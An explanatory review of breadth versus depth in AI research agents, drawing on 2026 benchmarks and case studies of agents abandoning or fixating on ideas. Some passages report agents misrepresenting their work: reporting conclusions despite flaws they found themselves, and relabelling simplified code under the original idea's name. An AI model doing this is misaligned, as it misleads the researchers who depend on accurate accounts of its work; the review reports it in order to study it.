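# Breadth and depth in AI research agents: why they may try many ideas briefly, and how to measure it

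## What do breadth and depth mean in an agent's research?

An AI research agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that proposes research ideas, writes and runs experiments to test them, and uses the results to choose its next step. Many of these agents study machine learning itself, since experiments in that field run entirely on computers. An agent might look for a way to train a small model faster or make an image classifier more accurate. Every run has a fixed budget of experiments, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The agent can spread this budget over many ideas or concentrate it on a few. Some observers report that agents spread it too thinly and drop ideas before fully developing any of them. Others report that agents keep making small changes to one early idea. People use "breadth" and "depth" loosely, so we need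 to define them before looking at the evidence.

### From proposal to next decision

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks whose rules show how an agent's working cycle runs. The agent starts with a task description, working code, the score of that code and a list of files it may edit. It proposes an idea based on earlier results, and an editor program changes the code accordingly. The changed code runs, and the agent reads the new score and decides what to try next. One step is one execution of the scoring command, so deliberating at length before an experiment uses no extra steps. After 100 steps, the benchmark takes the version that scored best and tests it on data the agent never saw. The run's trajectory is the full ordered record of its ideas, code, experiments, results and stated reasons.

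Breadth and depth both result from what the agent decides to do at the end of each cycle. It can repair a broken experiment, follow up on a result, return to something it tried earlier, or drop the idea and propose another.

The agent's decision should depend on what a score is evidence of. An idea is a proposed mechanism or explanation, and one idea can take many forms in code. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. An idea $x$ is a short text with a title, a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. An implementation process $g$ turns the text into runnable code, and a fixed verifier $v$ scores the code, so the idea's measured value is $f(x) = v(g(x))$. If testing idea $x_i$ uses $c(x_i)$ of a budget $N$, the agent must choose ideas $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to maximize $\max_i f(x_i)$ while keeping $\sum_i c(x_i) \le N$. Only the best score counts in this objective, so using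 budget to understand an idea is worthwhile only if it leads to a better score later.

Choi and colleagues assume for simplicity that each idea has exactly one implementation. Without that assumption, a low score is ambiguous, because the implementation may be at fault rather than the idea. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, that scores below an older design, the LSTM, because nobody has tuned it yet. A search guided by scores would continue with LSTMs, although the Transformer might overtake them once tuned. One poor result is therefore weak evidence against an idea, and an agent usually needs more experiments to tell a bad idea from a bad first attempt.

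### Breadth, depth and tuning

Breadth is the number of distinct ideas that a run tests. Depth is how much later experiments on an idea build on the results of earlier ones. Tuning means making small changes that leave the idea unchanged, such as using a new random seed or a new learning rate (which sets how much a model's weights change at each training step).

Depth is the easiest of these to get wrong, because it looks like a count of experiments. Juneja and colleagues store each experiment with its parent (the earlier experiment whose code it started from), its hypothesis, code, logs, score and depth in the resulting tree. This depth records only the experiment's position in the tree. Twenty successive changes of learning rate make a chain of twenty nodes, and the last may be based on no more understanding than the first. Research is deep in the fuller sense only if earlier results influence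 what the agent tries next. In one example from Juneja and colleagues, an agent inspects a failed run, sees that the model in training never received a reward, and proposes intermediate rewards instead of a bigger model.

The same edit can be tuning or add depth, depending on why the agent makes it. Lowering the learning rate just to see whether the score improves is tuning, but it adds depth if the last training run diverged at step 400 and the agent wants to know whether instability explains the poor score. An observer therefore needs to see the hypothesis as well as the code. Models do seem to favour tuning. When Juneja and colleagues simply asked for the next hypothesis, the answer was usually a small change to the learning rate.

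### Three invented runs

Suppose an agent can run 24 experiments to improve a bird photo classifier that makes too many errors on pictures from a new set of cameras. Here are three ways it could use them.

| | Ideas tested | Experiments per idea | What a later experiment takes from earlier ones | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 12 | 2 | At most a first impression | High | Low |
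| Run B | 2 | 12 | The answer to the previous question | Low | High |
| Run C | 1 | 24 | The best setting so far | Low | Low |

In run A, the agent blurs the backgrounds of the training pictures, sees a small gain, tries a second blur strength and moves on. It then runs two experiments on a larger network, two on a different loss function, two on cleaner labels, and so on until it has tried twelve ideas.

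Run B also begins by blurring backgrounds, on the hypothesis that the classifier has learned to recognise habitats instead of birds. Errors fall for woodland species but not for wading birds. To find out why, the agent uses hand-drawn outlines to blur the backgrounds of the wader pictures in the second experiment. Errors for waders now fall too, which suggests the automatic outlining tool was at fault. In the third experiment, the agent uses a tool that no longer cuts off long legs. Errors for waders fall, but mostly in daylight pictures, so in the fourth it examines pictures taken at dusk. After twelve such experiments, the agent turns to its other idea, that the new cameras render colour differently, and investigates it in the same way.

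Run C only varies the blur experiment, trying 24 combinations of blur strength, learning rate and random seed, and the score rises slowly. The run is long but not deep, because someone could have planned all 24 combinations beforehand and run them at once. That would have been impossible in run B, where the fourth experiment makes sense only after the third.

Breadth and depth are separate quantities. Run C has the least breadth of the three runs, but it is not the deepest. A run can also be high on both. For example, an agent with 240 experiments could run twenty linked experiments on each of twelve ideas.

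The budget links breadth and depth. Choi and colleagues' system splits a budget of $N$ executions equally among $B$ branches, each of which works on one selected idea, so a branch receives $\lfloor N/B \rfloor$ executions. With $N = 24$, each branch gets two executions if there are twelve branches and twelve if there are two, the same proportions as in runs A and B. The formula limits how far a branch can develop its idea, but the agent may not develop it that far. Later branches may also refine earlier ideas, so $B$ can overstate the number of distinct ideas.

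This doesn't determine which run ends with the best classifier. It might be Run C if the blur was the right idea and only its strength was wrong, or Run A if the one remedy that works was ninth on the list.

### Leaving too early and staying too long

Premature switching means leaving an idea when further work on it would have been worth more than the next idea. Fixation means staying with one idea, or small variations of it, when a different idea would have been worth more. Both definitions compare the agent's choice with an alternative it did not take.

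Suppose that in run A, after the agent has tried the blur twice, the next ten experiments on it would cut the error rate by three percentage points, while ten on other ideas would cut it by one. Leaving the blur at that point is premature. If the two numbers were swapped, leaving would be correct and staying would be fixation. The trajectory up to that point is the same in both cases, so how long an agent stays with an idea does not by itself prove either fault. An observer who sees only the path the agent took has to estimate the value of the other one. A single run can also contain both faults, if the agent abandons a good idea in the first hour and then stays with a mediocre one for the rest of the week.

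### What the scaffold decides beforehand

The model rarely makes these choices alone. It runs inside a scaffold, the program that supplies tools, memory and rules for choosing the next step. Many scaffolds determine much of a run's structure before the model proposes anything.

The first version of The AI Scientist, described in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), works in parallel chains, generating a collection of ideas and giving each its own short series of experiments. The model plans a list of experiments, runs one, takes notes, and plans again, up to five times. If an experiment crashes, the model gets up to four attempts to fix it. After the fifth experiment, the system moves on to writing the paper, however promising the idea looks. An agent that drops every idea after five experiments under this scaffold may be doing so only because of the limit.

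In tree search, the scaffold records every attempt as a node in a tree and picks a node to extend. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) hard-codes the rule for choosing the next step. The system drafts new solutions until it has a preset number of them, repairs broken ones within a limit, and otherwise improves an existing solution, typically the best so far. Each improvement is one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser, so that its effect on the score is easy to see. The system therefore explores broadly at the start and then makes a long series of small edits, whichever model it uses.

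AIRA, another tree-search scaffold, chooses nodes by a branch's average score plus a bonus if it has rarely visited that branch, so it keeps spending some of its budget on neglected branches. Its successor at Meta, *AIRA2* (2026), replaces fixed one-shot operations with agents that set the scope of their own actions and debug interactively, which leaves more of the decision to the model.

The later version of The AI Scientist, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), also searches a tree. Its four stages are a preliminary investigation, the tuning of settings, the main research agenda, and ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed). After each stage, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next stage starts from that node alone. The version that Zou and colleagues ran allots 20 per cent of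 the steps to tuning and 50 per cent to the main agenda.

Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch (2026), which uses *keep-if-better hill-climbing*, is the simplest of the common scaffolds. According to Karpathy's description, quoted in the guide *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent modifies the code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, checks the result, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. It runs about twelve experiments an hour and about a hundred overnight. Garry's List, in *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, praises the fixed five minutes for putting every kind of change on the same footing. However, the method disadvantages ideas that need two rounds of repair before they beat the current best, or an hour of training before they show any results. It discards the first rough version of such an idea, and in Zou and colleagues' implementation, only the current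 best code carries over from step to step.

*Evolving populations.* OpenEvolve keeps many programs in separate groups called islands. It mostly picks top scorers to modify, and occasionally copies the best programs between islands. Within each island, a five-by-five grid preserves variety by sorting programs by length and by how much their text differs. Neither property shows whether two programs use different ideas, so a full grid could in principle hold 25 versions of one idea.

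Zou and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.4, under six scaffolds of these four types and grouped each run's code versions into clusters by similarity. OpenEvolve produced about 8.0 clusters per hundred valid steps and Autoresearch about 3.4, yet OpenEvolve stayed the closest of the six to the starting code. Clusters of code are a rough stand-in for ideas, but the model was the same throughout, so the difference comes from the scaffolds. Researchers therefore need to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's before attributing a habit to the model.

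### The claim and its rival

The claim examined here is that research agents tend to work like run A, testing many ideas briefly and abandoning them before developing any, even when the budget would allow more. The rival claim is that they tend to work like run C, settling early on one idea and using the rest of the budget to try variations of it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model usage to work on the central question of each of two unpublished papers. Both agents tried several directions at first and gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, which fits the claim. Neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards, which fits the rival claim.

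The two faults may also occur in different models. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models try to rediscover the core idea of a published paper by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. They measured breadth by the number of separate lines of inquiry each model opened, and depth by how far it followed each one. GPT-OSS-120B opened an average of 13.7 lines per game and jumped between methods regardless of the answers, which the paper calls over-exploration. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 opened between 5.2 and 5.5 and kept listing variants within them, which it calls over-exploitation. In one game, DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned that a method relied on some statistic of a network's weights, then spent dozens of questions guessing which one. The models ran no experiments, so the game measures how they look for ideas separately from how they test them.

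Researchers sometimes support the rival claim by citing a different kind of narrowness. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas are more similar to one another than human papers from the same research areas are, with breadth scores of 0.554 and 0.599 respectively. The score measures similarity across a whole collection of ideas, so an agent whose ideas are all similar could still drop each one after two experiments.

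## Do agents give up on research ideas too early?

Agents sometimes give up on ideas too early, but they can also hold on to a conclusion for too long. Kirgis and colleagues read the full logs of their six-day runs, which are the best documented, and found both problems. The agents rejected ambitious hypotheses after tests too small to settle anything, then kept a weak conclusion for the rest of the run. Other studies cover more runs in less detail or use older models.

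### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the same question as an unpublished study, and the study's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer because the study is unpublished, and the graders have already spent months on the question. Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

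The first question was about the "personas" of language models, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour. Training a model further on cheerful text, for example, shifts its weights in some direction. The agent had to find out whether such directions can be used to measure, combine and control character traits, and whether they affect behaviour that the training did not target. The second question was about TabPFN, a model that reads a set of labelled table rows and predicts the labels of new ones. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed when the new rows differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that reacts only to harmful changes, using a feature specific to this kind of model.

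Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 of API credit (prepaid use of the model) and separate credit for graphics processors (GPUs). The researchers gave it five days and later added a sixth. The agent could check its remaining time and money at any time, and it could start subagents, which were fresh copies of the model without its memory of the run. One subagent reviewed drafts by looking only at the finished PDF, and three outside AI tools offered further reviews.

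The graders rejected both papers, giving the Personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They were impressed, though, by the literature reviews and by how smoothly the agents had run hundreds of GPU hours of experiments. The problems arose after the agents had formed their opening hypotheses, which both graders said resembled their own early approaches.

### Six approaches in fourteen hours

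Agents in pilot runs had committed to an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues barred agents from writing during the first 48 hours unless a subagent rated their exploration as sufficient. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods to compare. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent explored into the second day, but it committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

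The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within the first fourteen hours, an average of a little over two hours per approach. It had more than a hundred hours left, but it never revised its approach again. Instead, it argued that no detector of the required kind could exist and wrote a paper reporting that negative result.

The order in which the agents tested their ideas made the problem worse. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tried it on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, and moved to something more modest when the result disappointed. If such a test detected a real effect only three times in ten, it would reject seven in ten good ideas, and the agents used it on their best ideas first. According to David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, every rejection left the agent with a more limited and duller hypothesis than the last.

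The agents had not run out of credit when they made these decisions. The Personas agent used just over a third of its API budget and the TabPFN agent about 40 per cent, although their instructions encouraged them to spend the rest.

### Switching and fixation in the same logs

Kirgis and colleagues list both hasty commitment and poor backtracking among the agents' faults. To judge whether an agent dropped an idea too early, we need to know how good the idea was, and the graders' reviews give some evidence of that.

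The strongest example of premature switching is the Personas agent's decision to drop its planned main claim, that traits carry over to behaviours outside the training data, after an early test found no effect. In his review, Africa attributes the missing effects largely to the training texts, which were few and either hand-written or generated by the model itself. He also notes that such effects are hard to produce by default. A stronger test of the same idea was the obvious next step, and the agent had the resources to run it. Nobody has run that test, so the idea may still have been a bad one, but the agent didn't have enough evidence to know.

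Its neglect of the two other planned methods looks more like fixation. It stopped comparing methods once it had one encouraging result. Later in the run, it compared its approach with a rival way of steering the model, giving both the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's headline claim, so an earlier comparison would have been very useful.

The six TabPFN approaches are harder to classify. The agent rejected all six in fourteen hours, which suggests it switched too early, but Viet Nguyen, the grader, wrote that in his experience the internal signals it tried don't work. If so, the agent was right to drop them. Its mistake was to conclude from a few failed signals that no internal signal could work, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy.

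The agent then fixated on the negative claim. It went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject", and answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It could have started again by asking a subagent with an empty memory to look at the problem, but the agents rarely used subagents this way. The experiment may have encouraged them to stick with their existing ideas, because it required a paper and gave no option to report failure and stop. After the researchers extended the deadline, however, the Personas agent spent nine hours on a new method, which failed decisively.

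Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, report that their coauthors disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, and others see "epistemic lock-in", an inability to make productive use of feedback. Both would produce much the same log, because the agent would stay with its current idea whether it had no other ideas or had a better one and failed to switch.

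### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the Opus agents' problems, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also ran underpowered experiments and made no novel contribution. But it found and used a real dataset that shifted between settings, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

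GPT-5.6 Sol used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours unused, whereas the Opus agents stopped exploring with money to spare. GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of the run iterating on different hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate solution only when most of the credit was gone and too little remained to develop it fully. It had a few hundred dollars left to write the paper. Of all the runs in the study, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that agents search broadly at the expense of depth.

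The comparison can't show which model is more inclined to do either, because the scaffold changed along with the model, and the new scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left.

The study consists of five runs: two pilots without extended reasoning, the two main runs and this repeat. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. A bug forced OpenClaw to restart the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, and the agents lost some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because both runs failed in the same ways. The core team discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It has released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check them.

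The team plans follow-ups on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team is still seeking suitable access to it. For now, the shadow evaluations cover models from mid-2026.

### Failure rates in 800 runs

Estimating frequencies requires a larger sample. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields and ran each with eight combinations of model and scaffold. In the 70 open-ended tasks, the agent is told what the field believed and what remained unexplained, but not what the original paper did or found. The other 30 have a measurable target. Agents had four hours per run.

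Human experts examined complete runs and listed 45 failure patterns. An AI judge with access to the code, data and logs then labelled all 800 runs. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Five of the patterns concern how long agents stay with an idea. Each model ran 100 tasks, so the numbers in the last column are also percentages.

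| Pattern | Meaning | Share of all runs | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-lock | Stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses | 23.0% | GLM-5.2: 12; GPT-5 mini: 35 |
| Anchoring | Persisting on a dead-end path instead of planning anew | 20.2% | Opus 4.8: 11; Qwen3.7-Max: 28 |
| Premature termination | Giving up at the first sign of trouble in execution | 16.1% | Sonnet 5: 6; GPT-5 mini: 44 |
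| Local optimization | Adjusting minor settings instead of widening the search | 12.0% | GPT-5 mini: 5; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 19 |
| Infrastructure misdiagnosis | Mistaking a system error for a fault in the method | 6.4% | Opus 4.8: 2; GPT-5 mini: 13 |

The table cannot show whether agents more often stay with an idea too long or leave it too early. Three of the five patterns describe staying too long, but none of the 45 patterns the judge could choose from describes leaving a promising idea too early. Premature termination mostly refers to quitting the whole run. In one case, Qwen3.7-Max wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds.

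How often an agent quits also depends heavily on the model. Among the six of eight models that ran in the same scaffold, Claude Code, the quitting rate ranged from 6 per cent for Sonnet 5 to 23 per cent for Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5 mini quit in 44 per cent of its runs, which may partly reflect its different scaffold. Opus 4.8 quit in only 7 per cent of its runs, but the judge found frame-lock in 25 per cent of its runs, slightly above the average.

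The case studies contain clearer examples of ideas dropped too soon, though under other labels. In one, GLM-5.2 was working on image restoration when a strong pretrained model ran very slowly and then hung. The agent decided that such models were impractical on its hardware and switched to a weaker network, which finished below the best published result. Processes the agent had killed earlier had caused the problem because they were still blocking the GPU. The agent had noted this at one point in its log.

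MiniMax-M3 rejected an idea that was known to work. Its task was to predict how a robot should grasp objects, and it chose much the same method as the source paper. To save computation, it shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of the paper's 139. The method then succeeded on none of 50 test bins, and the agent declared the strong form of its hypothesis falsified. The source paper reports success rates of 82 to 91 per cent. This case is informative because usually nobody knows what an abandoned idea would have achieved with more work.

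In a third example, an agent's decision to give up on one problem was also a decision to keep working on another. The agent had to recover physical parameters in six sub-problems, and its score was the average improvement over a reference. After four attempts the average was −2.03, mostly because of a fluid flow problem that scored −12.1. The agent correctly identified this problem as the main obstacle, but after one more failed attempt it concluded that the data limited what was possible. It then turned to a sub-problem on which it already beat the reference and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which increased the average by 0.07. Halving the deficit on the flow problem would have increased it by about 1.0. Fei and colleagues call this misallocated effort, and the arithmetic supports them unless the agent was right about the data, which nobody checked.

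In 82.5 per cent of runs, the agent finds a serious flaw in its own work and reports the conclusion anyway. This is the most frequent pattern, and it resembles the Opus agents' habit of answering bad reviews with caveats. It is also a failure of depth, because the flaw should determine the agent's next experiment, but the agent doesn't run one.

All these rates are rough. Fei and colleagues consider the patterns that require judging the agent's reasoning, including the first four in the table, less reliable than those that leave a trace in the files. They also did not analyze whether failures depended on the time remaining, so some agents may have given up or searched narrowly because their four hours were running out.

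### Ideas that shrink during coding

An agent can also give up on an idea but keep using its name. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas and plans, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running 2025 models, wrote and ran the experiments. In the three attempts that failed, Claude Code met a technical obstacle and replaced the hard part of the idea with something simpler and more familiar, which Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift.

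One idea was to combine a learned simulator of an uncertain environment with a planner that searches a tree of possible futures, and to train the two together. The planner handled one situation at a time, but the training loop fed it whole batches. After an hour the run had completed less than 1 per cent of its steps, and it kept hitting the cloud service's time limits. Claude Code then dropped the tree search and rewrote the program to use actor-critic learning, a standard method in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. It said this kept the core idea of joint training. Another agent, which evaluated the results, noticed that the experiment's name no longer described its algorithm.

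It is hard to judge whether that switch was premature. The plan allowed six hours on one GPU, and Trehan and Chopra consider the original method infeasible within those limits, so some simplification was unavoidable and the larger error was in the plan. A different failed attempt is easier to judge. It was meant to train a simulator to reproduce the features a vision model detects in an image instead of the image's exact pixels. A single call in the code stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of the simulator it was meant to train, so the experiment could not test the idea, however long it ran.

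Such drift makes it harder to measure how long agents persist with an idea. Someone who counted experiments under each title would conclude that the first of these agents stayed on its idea to the end.

The pipeline also encouraged the agents to abandon ideas. At first it generated one hypothesis per idea, so even minor implementation errors led it to revise the whole idea. Trehan and Chopra switched to several hypotheses per idea so that the system could change one and keep the rest. They did not run a controlled comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. People ended most of the failed experiments, so the three failures are weak evidence of how long the agents would have kept trying on their own.

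In the fourth attempt, a change of direction added depth. The idea was to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings vary. The detector worked badly, so an agent responsible for revisions changed the question to why it had failed, and the new hypotheses built on the first results. Well-trained models often refuse in nearly identical words, and the detector classified prompts with such consistent answers as harmless. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. The TabPFN agent also ended up with a negative result, but it generalized from its failures instead of investigating them.

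### Long efforts that succeed

Agents can do more than shallow work in long runs. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark by Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, provides the data, baselines and test code of five recent papers, withholds the papers' methods, and requires agents to develop new ones. The tasks are so hard that only frontier models make progress, but those models occasionally produce strong results. This suggests that they are held back more by unreliability than by a fixed limit on what they can do.

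The mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that AI is strong in breadth and human experts are strong in depth. Patel's *Terence Tao* (2026) gives that part of the conversation the heading "AI makes papers richer and broader, but not deeper". Tao also explained why early results are a poor guide to an idea's value. Copernicus's model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but made worse predictions until Kepler worked on it. An agent that kept whichever model scored better would have discarded Copernicus's. Kepler did abandon one idea, a beautiful theory of nested geometric solids that missed the data by about 10 per cent, but he then spent years on the same data until he found that the orbits were ellipses.

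Tao's contrast quickly became outdated as a general statement about AI, because AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. A broad search might find a counterexample by chance, but a long proof is hard to find without depth because each step depends on earlier ones.

These successes apply only partly to the agents in this section. A finished proof does not show how many approaches the system dropped, or how soon. Mathematicians and proof-checking programs can also verify an argument step by step, whereas the Personas agent had only a null result from a small experiment and had to decide whether the idea or the test was at fault.

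## Do agents instead get stuck on one idea?

Several studies published in 2026 describe agents that narrow their search early and then keep adjusting what they already have. This supports the rival claim that agents get stuck on one idea, but narrowing is fixation only if a different idea would have worked better. Most of these studies measure the narrowing much better than they measure how much it hurt the results.

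### From exploring to refining

Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions, and many competitors publish their successive attempts, so researchers can compare how people and agents change course. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, ran agents on ten past competitions. They split each run into episodes, which begin with a new plan and end when the code earns a valid score. GPT-5 rated each episode from 0 to 4 for how new it was compared with everything earlier in the same run. Changing the learning rate counts as 0, switching from a single model to a cross-validated ensemble (several models trained on different parts of the data) counts as 2, and reframing the whole problem counts as 4. Three people also rated 300 episodes, and their ratings correlated with GPT-5's at 0.73.

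Novelty fell over time for both people and agents, but it fell faster for agents. A second model classified the reasoning of one agent, the open model Qwen3-32B running in AIDE. Early in a run, about 75 per cent of the reasoning concerned fundamentally different approaches. By the end, that share had fallen to about 25 per cent, while the share concerning adjustments to the current approach had risen from about 15 per cent to more than half.

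AIDE's rules probably cause part of that drop, since they lead to a long series of small edits with any model. But Bhushan and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B in AIRA with three different rules for choosing the next step, and novelty fell below 1 within a few episodes under all three. So the rule is not the whole cause, though the rest of the scaffold, which all three versions share, could still contribute.

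The comparison with people is uneven too. The human competitors had made at least eight submissions spread over most of a competition, and they could read each other's public code. The agents had eight hours, at most ten episodes, and nobody to give them new ideas during a run. More time may not have helped, though, since novelty stayed flat when the researchers extended some of the AIRA runs to 30 episodes.

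Newer models also narrow their search. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the best published model for each of 20 scientific benchmarks, in fields from ecology to dark-matter physics, with 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised scores by an average of 10.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8 and GPT-5.4, running in Codex, by 4.4. On every benchmark, at least one of the four beat the published result.

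The agents relied mostly on standard engineering. Their ideas were diverse in the early rounds, but once something worked they turned to exhaustive sweeps over settings and to ensembling, which combines the predictions of several trained models. An agent might find within the first hour that a particular activation function (the non-linear step between a network's layers) helped, then spend the rest of the run tuning seeds and learning rates around it. The agents also judged novelty poorly. Claude Code repeatedly treated a cosine learning-rate schedule, which has been standard for years, as a creative breakthrough. An agent that mistakes tuning for a new idea may not recognise that it has stopped exploring.

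Zhong and colleagues call this "exploration collapse" and describe it as a recurring pattern, but they don't report what share of runs it affected. They also had no human baseline, and a person with 12 hours and a working model might well spend the time tuning learning rates too.

### What narrowing costs

The Kaggle runs show little sign that sticking with one idea hurts scores. From one episode to the next, changes in novelty had almost no correlation with changes in score: −0.02 for GPT-5, and 0.06 and −0.03 for Qwen3-32B in its two scaffolds. But we would also expect this if new ideas start badly and need development, like the untuned Transformer that scores below an LSTM. Comparing neighbouring episodes would miss a benefit that arrives four episodes later.

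In one run, GPT-5 had to recognise diseases in photographs of cassava leaves. It began with a conventional approach, but by its fourth episode it was using one very different from the nearest human solutions. It then refined that approach until the run ended. Its accuracy stayed the same for six episodes in a row, and nothing in the scaffold prompted the agent to start exploring again.

Bhushan and colleagues found 92 episodes that were similarly novel and low-scoring. In 87 per cent of them, the agent refined the approach instead of abandoning it, and the median change in score was zero. This persistence counts against the claim that the agents generally switch ideas too early. But the researchers concluded that abandoning the approach didn't help either, so the 92 episodes are not clear cases of fixation.

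The scientific benchmarks provide better evidence that sticking to one idea hurts results, because Zhong and colleagues reran the agents with three short instruction files added. The first told the agent to read the literature and draft bold ideas before starting, the second covered managing experiments and GPUs, and the third told it to check every hour whether it was only tweaking settings. Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4 to 20.1 per cent, with better results on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's rose from 4.4 to 8.1 per cent.

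The largest improvement was on PFDelta, a benchmark for predicting power flow in an electrical grid. By default, Opus reduced the error by 64.4 per cent, mainly by adding the benchmark's own error measure to the training objective as an extra term and adjusting some settings. With the instruction files, Opus recognised that this measure follows from Kirchhoff's circuit laws and needs no labelled data. It made the measure the main training objective, then used the network's prediction as a starting point for solving the grid's equations. This reduced the error by 91.0 per cent, so the default run had stopped well short of what the same model could do in the same 12 hours.

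We can't attribute the whole difference to a wider search. The files also reduced the time that GPUs sat idle, so fuller use of the hardware may explain some of it. The researchers wrote the files after watching agents fail on these same benchmarks. Scores also vary between identical runs. With the files, GPT-5.4 went from 4.6 per cent better than the published model on PFDelta to 12.8 per cent worse.

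### Changing the architecture or only the settings

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) argues that agents do more than tune hyperparameters. Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Each experiment combined a backbone (a pretrained network that turns frames into features), an encoder that relates those features over time, and a set of training choices. Li grouped the experiments by architecture, meaning the combination of backbone and encoder, and found that differences between groups accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in scores. The other 6 per cent was variation among experiments with the same architecture. Li concluded that the agents were searching for architectures rather than only tuning.

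But the 94 per cent measures how much the architecture matters to the score, not how often the agents changed it. An agent that ran ten experiments on a terrible backbone and then a thousand on a good one could produce a similar figure after switching only once. When Li made the groups equal in size, the share fell to 50 per cent. Architecture also mattered on a second collision dataset, but that check used 31 randomly drawn configurations, so it is evidence about the task and not about how agents search.

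More than half of the experiments in the same campaign depended on one important decision. For the first ten days, the agents tried backbones made for still images. Then they proposed V-JEPA 2, which was made for video. They used it in 52.6 per cent of all experiments, including all of the best hundred. Among the V-JEPA 2 experiments, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 per cent of the variation in scores.

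That may have been the right decision. After the last major bug fix, the agents' best score in 50 experiments was 0.985, against 0.965 for 50 randomly drawn configurations. The comparison favors the agents, though, because they had weeks of earlier results to learn from. Late in the campaign, they also went outside the original search space by combining three backbones, and tried more than 50 variants of that design.

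Li also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly experiments spread over the available options. Entropy fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 as the agents converged on V-JEPA 2, but it later rose to 3.8. Li attributes the recovery to "diversity budgets" in the prompts, which periodically made the agents try neglected options. The recovery shows that agents can widen their search when told to, but is poor evidence of what they would do by default.

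### Caution after a bold failure

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed a single agent through about a hundred hypotheses over ten weeks. The agent had to improve an image classifier that could use attention (the mechanism by which a Transformer relates parts of its input) between feature channels but not between positions in the image. The agent made one change at a time, kept it if the new version beat the current best, and otherwise reverted it.

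The first change the agent kept, a standard feed-forward layer, raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, about 80 per cent of the total gain on the first dataset. Nine of the first 13 hypotheses succeeded, but only six of the next 29 did, with an average gain of 0.17 points. During this plateau the agent kept proposing plausible changes, nearly all of them to settings, and never concluded that it had exhausted them.

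The researchers then gave the agent access to the literature, let it change the code, and asked it for new mechanisms. The share of hypotheses that changed code rose from 5 to 76 per cent. The success rate rose only from 36 to 38 per cent, but the changes the agent found raised accuracy from 95.1 to 96.6 per cent. Because the researchers changed all three conditions at once, we can't tell which mattered.

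Whenever a clearly bold hypothesis failed, the agent also went back to small changes for several rounds, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It didn't propose bold ideas again until someone prompted it. This habit could produce both faults that observers report, because the agent drops the bold idea after one bad result, which may be too early, and then returns to variations on a familiar one, which may be fixation.

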